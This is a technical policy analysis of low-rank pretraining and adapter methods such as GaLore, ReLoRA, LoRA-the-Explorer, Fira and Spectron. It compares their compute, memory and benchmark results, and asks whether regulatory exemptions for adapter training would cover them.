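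This makes low-rank gradients plausible but does not show that their rank is low enough for GaLore. The general bound that Zhao and colleagues derive limits the rank to half the matrix's width. At width 4,096 that is 2,048, twice the rank they used. The general proof also does not cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models, although the paper treats one transformer matrix separately under simplifying assumptions.

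Its convergence theorem has a similar limitation, because it covers a simpler algorithm than the one used in the experiments. The theorem assumes that P never changes, that the optimizer takes plain gradient steps instead of using Adam, and that A, B and C change slowly as the weights change. Under these conditions the compressed gradient shrinks to zero, but the gradient outside the chosen directions may still be large. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees good progress only within those directions.

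### When GaLore fails to converge

A developer estimates the gradient from one batch of text at a time, so G is the true gradient plus noise. He, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* that this noise can stop GaLore from reaching a minimum. Early in training, the true gradient is large and mostly determines the strongest directions in G. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the SVD increasingly selects directions of noise. If the true gradient has no component in those directions, the projection removes it and the model stops improving.

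Their counterexample is a small quadratic problem on which GaLore stalls but ordinary training does not, because the noise occupies r directions that the true gradient never enters. They also prove that there are problems on which GaLore fails at every rank below the full one, with every refresh interval and every optimizer running inside the subspace. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection*, tried a version with a 20 by 20 matrix, strong noise of rank 12 and a projection of rank 12. The noise filled the projection, and GaLore made no useful progress.

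He et al. also proved that GaLore converges if there is no noise, if the noise is spread evenly over all directions, or if the batch used to choose P grows with the length of the run. They consider none of these conditions realistic for language models. Their fix, GoLore, picks P at random so that noise cannot determine the choice. Because the SVD finds better directions early on, they recommend using GaLore for most of the run and random directions for the last part. In a 60-million-parameter pretraining run, perplexity fell sharply after the switch. That run used Adam, but the proof covers only plain momentum.

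Pan and colleagues keep the SVD and correct its bias. In each period they choose a few layers at random and train them on the part of the gradient that the projection would have discarded, scaled up so that the errors cancel on average. They combined this with Muon, a newer optimizer, and proved that the result converges as fast as Muon itself. After pretraining 350-million-parameter models, they measured average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks:

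| | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Muon, full training | 38.18 |
| Corrected GaLore with Muon | 37.42 |
| AdamW (a variant of Adam), full training | 37.12 |
| GaLore | 36.58 |

The bias seems to cost something here, though the whole range is only 1.6 points.

More recently, Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, questioned whether there is a stable subspace to find. Thomas split a batch in two at a single training step of a 160-million-parameter model and computed the 128 strongest gradient directions from each half. Only about 39 directions were reproducible, and the number fell in larger models, to about 21 at 6.9 billion parameters. The other directions depended mostly on which texts were in the batch. Averaging more gradients did not solve the problem, because beyond the first few directions the strengths decline too smoothly to provide a natural cutoff.

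According to Thomas, GaLore works anyway for the same reason. If the weaker directions are all about equally strong, it hardly matters which of them P contains. During training of a 1-billion-parameter model at rank 128, the projection kept a steady 67% to 73% of the squared gradient, even though P changed almost completely at every refresh.

A refresh disrupts Adam because its running averages still refer to the old directions. Thomas tested two remedies on the 1-billion-parameter model, with three runs for each setting. Standard GaLore reached a perplexity of 22.07. Making Adam's squared-gradient average decay ten times faster lowered this to 19.28. LDAdam, an existing method that converts the averages to the new directions and also feeds back the discarded part of the gradient, reached 18.73. Combining the two remedies lowered perplexity to 16.92. These results show that GaLore can be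 improved a good deal, but Thomas did not run full training with the same settings, so they don't show how far behind full training standard GaLore was.

There is some disagreement about random directions. The Meta researchers found that a purely random P made results significantly worse. Thomas suggests that the SVD is worth computing mainly early in training, when more of the directions are reproducible. That would also fit the late switch He and colleagues recommend.

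### Results up to 7 billion parameters

The convergence problems have had little visible effect in the published pretraining runs. Zhao and colleagues tested GaLore in the same experiments where ReLoRA, run without its warm start, fell well behind. Shivagunde and colleagues later repeated the comparison at the three smaller model sizes. The table shows perplexities from both studies and Zhao and colleagues' estimates of the memory needed for weights and optimizer state.

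| | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, original test | 34.06 | 25.08 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
| GaLore, original test | 34.88 | 25.36 | 18.95 | 15.64 |
| Full training, repeat | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 | not tested |
| GaLore, repeat | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 | not tested |
| Memory, full training (GB) | 0.36 | 0.76 | 2.06 | 7.80 |
| Memory, GaLore (GB) | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 4.38 |

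At 1 billion parameters, the difference of 0.08 points corresponds to about 0.005 in the loss, a fifth of the gap that ReLoRA left at 1.3 billion even with a warm start. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the rank to 1,024, GaLore did slightly better than full training. The replication found somewhat larger gaps at 130 and 350 million parameters, but it confirms that GaLore comes close to full training. Shivagunde and colleagues also compared the total change in the weights over training. Of the five low-rank methods they tested, GaLore produced a change whose singular values were most like those from full training.

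Zhao and colleagues compared GaLore with 8-bit Adam on a 7-billion-parameter model over 150,000 steps and 19.7 billion tokens. GaLore had slightly better perplexity after 40,000 steps (17.94 against 18.09, where lower is better) and slightly worse perplexity at the end (14.65 against 14.61). The final difference of 0.04 between two single, untuned runs is too small to show that noise does more harm late in training, although the reversal is consistent with that.

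The run was also very short for a model of this size, with fewer than three tokens per parameter, compared with 18 in the largest ReLoRA run. That is why the model finished only about one point of perplexity better than the 1-billion-parameter model, despite having seven times as many parameters. Such a short run is a weak test of the method because its known weakness appears near the end of training.

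### GaLore 2: 500 billion tokens

*GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer test at Meta. The team used 256 H100s (data-center GPUs one generation newer than the A100) to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with GaLore on 500 billion tokens, again at rank 1,024. They trained a second model with 8-bit Adam for comparison. GaLore's validation loss was higher for the first 150 billion tokens, lower between about 200 and 380 billion, and then higher again for a while. The two losses were close at the end.

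By the 6ND rule, the two 7-billion-parameter GaLore runs took:

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 19.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Zhao and colleagues)

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 500 × 10⁹ = 2.1 × 10²² FLOP (Su and colleagues)

The second run was about 140 times as large as the biggest ReLoRA run and used more than a quarter as much compute as the European Commission's worked example of a 3.8-billion-parameter model. GaLore, unlike ReLoRA, therefore has direct evidence at a scale that regulators are considering.

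The scores on downstream tasks are less informative than the loss curves because both models did poorly. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, GaLore scored 25% and the comparison model 26%, which is what guessing would give, so the test can't distinguish them. A few tests are more useful because both models were clearly above chance. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, each scored 49%, and on a set of easy science questions GaLore scored 52% and the comparison model 54%. Su and colleagues highlight GaLore's lead in recognizing paraphrases, but most of it comes from a yes-or-no task on which GaLore scored 53% and the comparison model 48%.

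Glentis and colleagues are less optimistic about GaLore's scaling. In their benchmark, its perplexity improved more slowly with added compute than that of other memory-saving optimizers, which they attribute to information lost in projection. Meta's long run does not show such a decline, but that evidence comes from a single pair of runs at one model size.

GaLore's memory advantage also shrinks on large clusters, where developers commonly use sharding to divide the weights and optimizer state among the GPUs. With an 8-billion-parameter model on just two GPUs, Su and colleagues measured 72.8 gigabytes per GPU with GaLore and 77.6 with AdamW, a saving of 6%. On 256 GPUs, each would hold only a 256th of the optimizer state even without GaLore. Large developers therefore have little technical reason to choose GaLore, but an exemption that covered it would give them a legal reason to do so.

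### Why GaLore does not save arithmetic

GaLore must compute the full weight gradients, which LoRA skips, before it can compress them, so it needs the full 6ND of training compute. He and colleagues count another 4rmn operations per step for projecting the gradients down and back, compared with 6mn for every token in the batch. At rank 512 and the batches of 131,000 tokens that Zhao and colleagues used, the projections add 0.3% to the compute.

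The SVD can be a bigger burden. Su and colleagues report that it took up to 20 minutes per refresh for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their long run had roughly 950 refreshes, so the exact method could have added 13 days. They switched to a randomized approximation that was 15 times faster and just as accurate.

Zhao and colleagues put GaLore's slowdown at 17% compared with 8-bit Adam. On a 1-billion-parameter model, GaLore processed 1,020 tokens per second and 8-bit Adam 1,205 when both updated layer by layer. Without layer-by-layer updates, GaLore was 29% slower, at 1,109 tokens per second against 1,570. These tests used batches of only 256 tokens. Projection takes the same amount of computation whatever the batch size, so it should matter less in a real pretraining run, where batches are larger.

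A lower rank saves memory but can increase the total arithmetic. In a test with 130-million-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues found that rank 128 reached a lower loss than rank 512 did in 20,000 steps, but only when it trained for 80,000. A rule that treated a low rank as a sign of a small run would misjudge which of these runs was larger.

However, He et al. show that a developer can get the same result as GaLore with an adapter. The developer replaces B with P and freezes it, starts A at zero, trains only A, and merges the product of P and A into the weights whenever P changes. Each step then changes the weights exactly as GaLore would. Because the gradient of A is already the compressed gradient, the software needs the full gradient only when it refreshes P.

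For a square matrix of width n and an adapter of rank r, the adapter version takes 2n² + 5nr multiply-adds per token, where ordinary training takes 3n². It takes less arithmetic only if the rank is below a fifth of the width. At width 4,096, it would take 8% more arithmetic than ordinary training at rank 1,024 and 28% less at rank 128. The large published runs used a rank of a quarter of the width, so the adapter version would not have reduced their compute.

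### Whether GaLore counts as adapter training

In its usual form, GaLore updates the full weight matrices at every step and produces an ordinary model, with no adapter or frozen base model. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, distinguishes it from LoRA for this reason and calls it a way of saving training memory. *OmniOpt* (2026), a taxonomy of optimizers, classes it as an optimizer. An exemption for adapters trained on a frozen base model would not cover GaLore.

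Other wordings might cover GaLore, because "parameter-efficient" can refer to several different quantities. GaLore can change all 16.8 million weights in the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so a definition that counts those weights would put the share trained at 100%. But Adam keeps averages for only 4.2 million numbers, so a definition based on what the optimizer tracks would put the share at 25%. A definition based on low-rank updates would also cover GaLore, since the change at each step has a rank of at most 1,024.

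GaLore has no warm start, so an exemption for low-rank updates would cover the whole run from random weights onward, including all 2.1 × 10²² FLOP of the Meta run. The exemption would therefore have greater consequences than with ReLoRA, whose warm start would still count toward a compute threshold.

The adapter version complicates even the narrow wording. Between merges it trains an adapter on a frozen matrix, but it produces the same weights as the optimizer version, which freezes nothing. If a rule depended only on whether the base stayed frozen during each stage, it could exempt the adapter version and regulate the optimizer version. Treating them alike would require counting a merge as a change to the base weights.

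## Later low-rank methods and how they compare

Researchers have proposed many more low-rank pretraining methods since ReLoRA and GaLore. They differ in what they make low-rank, which affects how much arithmetic a run takes and how large the finished model is. In LoRA-the-Explorer, many workers train separate adapters and periodically merge them. Of the published methods, it comes closest to building a model out of many small fine-tunes.

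### Updates, gradients or weights

Shivagunde and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Adapter methods such as ReLoRA make the update low-rank by training thin matrices beside a full weight matrix and merging them into it. SwitchLoRA periodically swaps parts of an adapter instead of replacing it whole, and LoQT applies the adapter approach to quantized models, which store each weight in a few bits.

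Optimizer methods such as Fira, MoARa and LoRA-Pre follow GaLore. They train the full weights and compress the gradient or the optimizer state.

Factorized methods make the weights themselves low-rank. Each layer consists of two thin matrices, B and A, instead of a full matrix, from the first training step to the finished model. CoLA, SLTrain and LORO are variants of this approach.

Only factorized methods shrink the model, and with it the arithmetic. A factorized square matrix of width n and rank r contains 2nr numbers, and training takes three multiply-adds per number for each token, or 6nr in total. An adapter of the same rank needs those 6nr as well, but it also needs 2n² for the frozen matrix. At width 4,096 and rank 1,024, the comparison is as follows:

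| | Multiply-adds per token (millions) | Share of full training | Numbers in the finished matrix (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 50.3 | 100% | 16.8 |
| Adapter beside a full matrix | 58.7 | 117% | 16.8 |
| GaLore, without the projections | 50.3 | 100% | 16.8 |
| Factorized matrix | 25.2 | 50% | 8.4 |

(The saving requires software that multiplies by A and then by B. Software that first multiplies B and A out into a full matrix loses most of it.)

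When an official applies the 6ND rule to a factorized model, N should be the number of trainable parameters, because the computation uses no other weights. In an adapter run, N also includes the frozen model's parameters.

### LoRA-the-Explorer: many adapters at once

ReLoRA trains its adapters one after another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters*, trained them side by side, starting from random weights and with no warm start. Their method works like this:

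1. Give every worker a copy of the current weights and its own adapter for each linear layer. The copies can be quantized to save memory.
2. Let each worker train its adapters for T steps on its own share of the data, with its own optimizer.
3. Collect the adapters, average their products and add the result to the main weights.
4. Send the new weights to all the workers and return to step 2.

With N workers and a scaling constant s, the merge in step 3 is

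new W = W + (s/N) × (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_N A_N).

The ranks therefore add up across workers within a single cycle, whereas ReLoRA needs a series of restarts. In their main experiments, Huh and colleagues used 32 workers with adapters of rank 64, for a total rank of 2,048. The largest dimension of their main test model was 1,536, so this was enough in principle to change every matrix in all its directions. As a rule of thumb, they recommend that the number of workers times the rank exceed the model's largest dimension.

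If the workers merge after every step, this is equivalent to training all the adapters as one large adapter. When they merge less often, each worker computes its updates without the others' latest changes.

ReLoRA depends on clearing most of the optimizer state at each restart, but Huh and colleagues got better results when they kept each worker's A matrix and optimizer state after a merge. They suspect that relearning them wastes steps. The adapters did not drift toward the same directions. They overlapped least, and the model did best, when they started from different random values and were trained on different data.

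Most of the experiments used ViT-S, an image model with 22.9 million parameters that splits a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The table shows its accuracy with 32 workers at rank 64 on ImageNet100, a set of about 130,000 images in 100 categories.

| Steps between merges | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70.67 |
| 10 | 73.73 |
| 20 | 66.80 |
| 50 | 65.43 |
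| 100 | 61.04 |
| Full training | 71.97 |

When the adapters were merged every ten steps, the method did slightly better than full training, although its test loss was slightly worse (1.79 against 1.78). When they were merged every 100 steps, it was 11 points behind. The method therefore only partly resembles a series of small fine-tunes, because a fine-tune normally runs for much longer than ten steps and doesn't depend on 31 others finishing at the same moment. With batches of 4,096 images and 1,200 passes through the data, the ten-step run needed about 3,800 merges and 120,000 separate stretches of adapter training. Huh and colleagues averaged the adapters in the simplest way. They think smarter merging might permit longer intervals, but they left that to future work.

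They also trained ViT-S on the full ImageNet-1K, which has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Ordinary training reached 68% accuracy after 300 passes through the data. LoRA-the-Explorer was ahead for much of the run, but it was about 5% short at 300 passes and needed about 420, or 40% more, to catch up. Huh and colleagues attribute the slow finish mainly to noise, because the workers split each batch and each adapter learns from only a thirty-second of it.

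The extra passes raise the total arithmetic. ViT-S has a width of 384, so rank 64 is exactly one sixth of the width, and at that ratio an adapter takes as much arithmetic as training a square matrix outright. On the larger feed-forward matrices it takes an eighth less. Over the whole model, each pass takes about 92% of the usual arithmetic, so 420 passes take roughly 28% more than 300 ordinary ones. Split among 32 workers, the total is about 4% of an ordinary run for each. An official who counted every worker as a separate project would therefore find 32 very small ones, although together they used more compute than a single conventional run.

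In return, the workers can use smaller machines. Huh and colleagues estimate that with the frozen weights quantized to four bits, each worker would need a GPU with about a third of the usual memory, though each step would take 20% longer. They did not test this on a scattered network of machines. In the notes to their code, *LoRA-the-explorer (LTE)* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), they say they used it mainly to emulate distributed training.

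The evidence for language models is thin. Huh and colleagues list two small models, one with 10.7 million parameters trained on Shakespeare's works and one with 124.4 million trained on a collection of simple stories. In both tests the workers merged after every step, so neither test covers language-model training in which workers train separately for several steps between merges. While preparing the code for release, Huh and colleagues also found that their transformers had used a nonstandard scaling factor in the attention layers, and that the standard one would need different settings.

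Besides the adapters, Huh and colleagues trained the embedding layer in full on every worker and averaged the copies at each merge. An exemption that required every original weight to stay frozen would therefore not cover this run or ReLoRA.

### Fira and MoARa: more from a compressed gradient

GaLore discards the part of the gradient that lies outside its chosen directions. Fira, by Chen and colleagues, uses that part too, without keeping running averages for it. In the notation of the GaLore steps, Adam turns the compressed gradient R into N. Fira divides the length of each column of N by the length of the same column of R to find how much Adam scaled it, then scales the discarded part of that column by the same ratio. For example, if Adam turns a column of length 0.01 into one of length 0.5, Fira multiplies the discarded part of that column by 50. Fira then adds both parts to the update.

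Fira's optimizer state is as small as GaLore's, but each step can change the matrix in every direction. An exemption for "low-rank updates" would therefore cover GaLore but not Fira, even though a developer would choose either method for the same reason. A definition based on the size of the optimizer state would cover both.

GaLore gives the same rank to all seven large weight matrices in a Llama-style transformer layer. In *MoARa*, Kim and Kwak (2026) measured how well the projection preserved each matrix's gradient, then cut the rank of one matrix at a time to see how much worse the model became. Cutting the rank of the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens attend to which, did little harm. The last feed-forward matrix had by far the worst-preserved gradient. MoARa halves the rank of the query and key matrices and doubles the rank of that feed-forward matrix, which leaves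 the sum of the ranks unchanged.

MoARa also splits each row of the gradient into short blocks, typically of 32 to 128 numbers, and stores each block's norm separately. GaLore then compresses only the blocks' directions, so the projection no longer distorts their norms.

Kim and Kwak trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture from random weights. Standard GaLore took 150,000 steps to reach its final perplexity. With MoARa, the model reached that perplexity in 94,000 steps, which cut the number of steps by 37% and the training time by 57 hours. If the batches were the same size as in Zhao and colleagues' 150,000-step run, training compute fell from about 8.3 × 10²⁰ to 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

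The saving looks large partly because GaLore's curve is nearly flat by then, so a small improvement in the model corresponds to many training steps. After the full 150,000 steps, MoARa's perplexity was only 2.8% lower than GaLore's, a difference of about 0.03 in the loss. The 7-billion-parameter comparison also covers only standard GaLore, so it shows that GaLore had room for improvement but not how MoARa compares with full training.

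Reallocating rank is the more dependable of MoARa's two changes. Kim and Kwak tried it on six optimizers at 350 million parameters, and each one reached its usual final perplexity in 8% to 28% fewer steps. The other change, splitting the gradient into blocks, helped GaLore, Fira and one other method, but it made two methods that constantly adjust their directions much worse. For example, it raised LDAdam's perplexity from 17.60 to 24.01.

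### Models made only of thin matrices

CoLA puts a nonlinear function σ between the two thin matrices, so a layer computes y = Bσ(Ax) instead of y = Wx. The σ prevents B and A from being merged into a single equivalent matrix, which makes the bottleneck a permanent part of the model's design.

SLTrain adds a sparse (mostly zero) matrix S to the product BA, so W = BA + S. The altered table in the first section has this form, with six numbers describing its rank-1 part and one more, with its position, describing the changed corner. A few scattered entries can raise the rank of a matrix with little extra storage. LORO keeps the plain product BA and changes the optimizer, using geometric methods designed for low-rank matrices.

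Plain factorization tends to make training unstable. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, traced the problem to the way the two factors interact. Doubling A and halving B leaves their product unchanged, so nothing keeps the size of either factor in check. One optimizer step changes the product by

ΔB × A + B × ΔA + ΔB × ΔA

and a small change to B therefore has a large effect when A has grown large. In a layer they examined, the largest singular value of this combined change was 10 to 30 times as high as in ordinary training.

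Their remedy, Spectron, limits the combined change directly. It sets all the singular values of each factor's update to 1, as the Muon optimizer does, then multiplies both updates by η/(a + b + 1), where η is the learning rate and a and b are the largest singular values of A and B. This keeps the largest singular value of the product's change to at most η. If a and b are both 4, for example, each factor's update is multiplied by η/9. These steps add less than 1% to the arithmetic.

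Janson and colleagues trained factorized models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with the rank set to a quarter of the width. At 454 million parameters, Spectron reached a perplexity of 12.11, compared with 14.57 for AdamW. An earlier method that trains full matrices alongside the low-rank factors for the first half of the run reached 13.70, and the full matrices added about 25% to the computation.

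The 454-million-parameter model also matched the loss of an ordinary 780-million-parameter model trained with the same compute. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model must have processed about 1.7 times as much text. Factorization made the model 42% smaller, so it takes less compute to run, but did not reduce the compute needed to reach that loss. The two runs would therefore count equally toward a compute threshold, but the factorized model would count as 42% smaller under a parameter threshold. The factorized models also took longer to train, because Janson and colleagues did not yet have software optimized for them.

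To see whether the pattern holds at other sizes, they did 39 training runs on models with 47 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using up to 3.57 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The best size for a factorized model grew with compute C as C^0.479, compared with C^0.49 in the Chinchilla scaling rule for ordinary models. From this difference, they estimate that factorized models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could take up to 50% less compute to run.

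That estimate is fragile, and the matched pair of models is better evidence. The estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly three million from a difference of 0.011 between two exponents. It also assumes that the two formulas have the same leading constant, which makes the answer depend on the unit of compute. With C in FLOP, the saving at 10²⁶ FLOP is 48%, but with C in trillions of FLOP it is 30%.

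### What similar perplexities can hide

Shivagunde and colleagues compared all three families under the same conditions. They trained models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters on C4 with GaLore, Fira, CoLA, SLTrain and ReLoRA, the last without its warm start, and compared them with full training. The perplexities of the three methods not yet covered were:

| | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
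| Full training | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 |
| Fira | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 |
| CoLA | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 |
| SLTrain | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 |

Fira beat full training at every size tested. Kim and Kwak also found it well ahead of GaLore at 350 million parameters, where it scored 16.85 against GaLore's 19.48. Its lead over full training is less certain, because each figure comes from a single run and better-tuned full training might close the gap.

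CoLA nearly matched full training at 350 million parameters with a rank one quarter of the model's width, which halved the arithmetic for its square matrices. This seems to imply a saving in compute that Janson and colleagues did not find, but they trained their ordinary models with Muon, which may have made those models harder to match.

The main purpose of the study was to look beyond perplexity. Shivagunde and colleagues computed 16 measures of the trained models, covering the shape of the loss around each model, the singular values of its weights, its internal activations, and the path between one model and another. For the path, they took two models and blended their weights in varying proportions:

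blend = (1 − β) × model 1 + β × model 2, with β between 0 and 1.

If the loss stays low for every β, the two solutions lie in the same valley. Between methods it did not. The worst blend had a loss about 2 to 8 higher than the average of the two models, and the barrier grew as training went on. Even a barrier of 2 means that perplexity is more than seven times as high. (CoLA had to sit out this test because its layers don't reduce to ordinary matrices.)

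The barriers do not prove that low-rank training finds a different kind of solution. Huh and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that networks starting from different random weights may need their parameters reordered before they line up. Two ordinary runs could therefore also have a barrier between them. Shivagunde and colleagues trained only one model per method and size, so they could not measure the barrier between two ordinary runs.

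The similarity of a model's activations to those of full training is evidently a poor guide to its quality. ReLoRA's activations were the closest to those of full training at all three sizes, but its perplexity was by far the worst. CoLA's activations pointed in directions unrelated to those of full training at every layer, yet it performed nearly as well.

The methods ranked differently on 11 tests of language and reasoning than they did by perplexity. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size, but CoLA led in several categories at 130 and 350 million parameters. Perplexity was still a good general guide. When Shivagunde and colleagues predicted test scores for a model size they had left out, predictions based on validation loss alone had a correlation of 0.87 with the real scores. Adding eight of their other measures raised the correlation to 0.91. They chose those eight because each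 had a consistent relationship with the scores at all three sizes, including the one left out, so part of the improvement may come from the selection.

For regulators, this means that a model pretrained with low-rank updates that has good perplexity may still perform somewhat better or worse in use than that figure suggests. The study gives no evidence that such models are harmless or much less capable, at least below a billion parameters.

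### The largest runs

The families have very different records at scale. The table lists the larger experiments, with estimates of their compute. The estimate for LoRA-the-Explorer counts each of the 49 patches in an image as a token, and the one for MoARa assumes GaLore's batch size and the full 150,000 steps.

| | What is low-rank | Parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-the-Explorer on ImageNet-1K | updates | 23 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
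| Spectron, largest budget | weights | up to 1.5 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| ReLoRA with warm start | updates | 1.3 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GaLore with MoARa | gradients | 7 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| GaLore at Meta | gradients | 7 billion | 2.1 × 10²² |

Meta's GaLore run is the largest of these, with about 25 times the compute of the MoARa run and 7,000 times that of LoRA-the-Explorer. GaLore, which trains the full weights at every step, therefore has the strongest evidence at scale, and LoRA-the-Explorer, the closest of these methods to a set of small fine-tunes, has the weakest. Even Meta's run is small by current standards, since Janson and colleagues take 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much, as a contemporary training budget.

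Meta's run also comes closest to adoption by a leading developer, but it was a research comparison of two optimizers. Janson and colleagues write that practitioners have rarely used low-rank weights to pretrain large language models, which they attribute to the full-rank workarounds that earlier methods needed. But frontier companies publish few details of their training, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence about what they do internally.

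## Long adapter training on a model that already exists

Low-rank methods do worst early in pretraining, as ReLoRA's results without a warm start showed. A developer can skip that stage by downloading an open-weight model, whose maker has already done the full-rank training and published the weights. Li and colleagues note that only a few organizations can pretrain the largest models, while many more can start from a published one.

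Long adapter training on an existing model may matter more to an exemption than training from random weights. A law that exempts adapter training would still count ReLoRA's full-rank warm start, but a developer who starts from a downloaded model or one of its own older models does no full-rank training in the new run. The exemption could then cover the entire run unless the law also counts the base model's compute.

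People can already download the base model, so the exemption matters only for the capability a developer can add to it. There is good evidence that a single adapter can improve a capable model a great deal. There is much less evidence for the separate claim that a series of merged adapters can replace pretraining, though the two are easily confused.

### What the base model contributes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained adapters on 15 saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. When the base model had been trained on only 9 billion tokens, a very small adapter could raise its accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. But on questions about science and expert subjects, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until the base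 had been trained on 105 billion tokens.

By the 6ND rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens takes about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 30 times the compute of the largest ReLoRA run. The main stage of OLMo's pretraining continued to 3.9 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly eight times the compute Meta used to train a model of the same size on 500 billion tokens with GaLore, and anyone can download the OLMo model and benefit from that compute for free.

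The adapter in this experiment was simpler than LoRA. It adds one list of numbers to each layer's output, the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the frozen model. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, models with this adapter averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% with a rank-8 LoRA adapter and 62.0% with no adapter. Gröger and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

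In some cases, though, LoRA can evidently teach things that the base model has not yet learned. At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, a rank-8 LoRA adapter got the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the fixed addition worked for only 7 or 8. These adapters were also small and trained on ordinary task datasets, so the results don't show what a much longer run could add.

### How much an adapter can hold

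*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured adapter capacity by having adapters memorize random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, for a total of 704 bits. Random text has no patterns to learn, so if the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference. The table gives results for a tiny base model with 2.2 million parameters.

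| | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2,200,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Adapters therefore store somewhat less information per parameter than full training does, but they hold less overall mainly because they have fewer parameters. A rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues estimate that, at 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. They consider this a lower bound because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped.

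Pretraining the base model did not increase how much an adapter could store. When the researchers let the adapter rescale the network's output, it stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a frozen network of random weights and 2.96 on a pretrained network. A good base supplies skills and knowledge to build on, but the adapter's capacity depends mostly on its own size.

Thinking Machines uses a similar estimate to predict when LoRA will underperform full fine-tuning. A typical loss of 0.69 nats per token equals one bit, so memorizing a dataset takes at most about one bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 1.4 billion bits, enough to memorize about 1.4 billion tokens.

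This is a rough guide, not a hard limit. Learning general patterns takes fewer bits than memorizing the text, and ordinary pretraining also uses far more data than a model can store. At 3.95 bits per parameter, OLMo-2-7B could store about 28 billion bits, yet it trained on 3.9 trillion tokens. When Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on instruction and reasoning data, the high-rank adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. The low-rank adapters fell behind that curve, and they did so sooner at lower ranks.

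They also found that LoRA's performance suffers more than full fine-tuning's when batches are large, and that a higher rank does not fix this. The cause is probably that training two multiplied matrices works differently from training one. The test used only 10,000 examples, and both methods did best with small batches. Still, large pretraining runs use big batches to keep many GPUs busy, so this weakness could make adapters less suitable for them.

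### Billions of tokens through one adapter

The best-known test of LoRA on large amounts of text is older. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They compared full training with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the weight matrices, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They also tried instruction tuning, which uses much smaller sets of questions and answers. The table shows the best scores on HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

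| | Best adapter, rank 256 (%) | Best full training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 |

In continued pretraining, the gap between adapter and full training grew with the amount of data. Full training on 4 billion tokens of code scored 21.8%, about the same as the adapter scored on 20 billion. At rank 256 and width 4,096, an adapter step takes about 79% of the arithmetic of a full step, so the adapter needed roughly four times the compute to match that score (6.7 × 10²⁰ against 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP). In mathematics, the adapter never matched the 22.4% that full training scored on 4 billion tokens.

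A clear ordering by rank appeared after the first billion tokens of code, about when the capacity estimate would predict. Biderman and colleagues also examined how full training had changed the weights. After just 0.25 billion tokens, capturing 90% of the change took a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, and the required rank rose with more data. They point out that a low-rank solution might still exist even if full training doesn't find it. They recommended LoRA for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

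Adapters preserved more of what the base model already knew. After 20 billion tokens of code, the adapted model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, while the fully trained model averaged 54.5%. After training on mathematics, the two scored almost the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, though it could forget more at high learning rates.

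In the instruction-tuning experiments, the best code adapter made four passes through a dataset of 73 million tokens, which takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP and would fall below any plausible compute threshold. It scored more than twice as high as the adapter trained on 20 billion tokens, with around a seventieth of the compute. The difference came from the data, which GPT-4 had helped write and which closely resembled the test problems.

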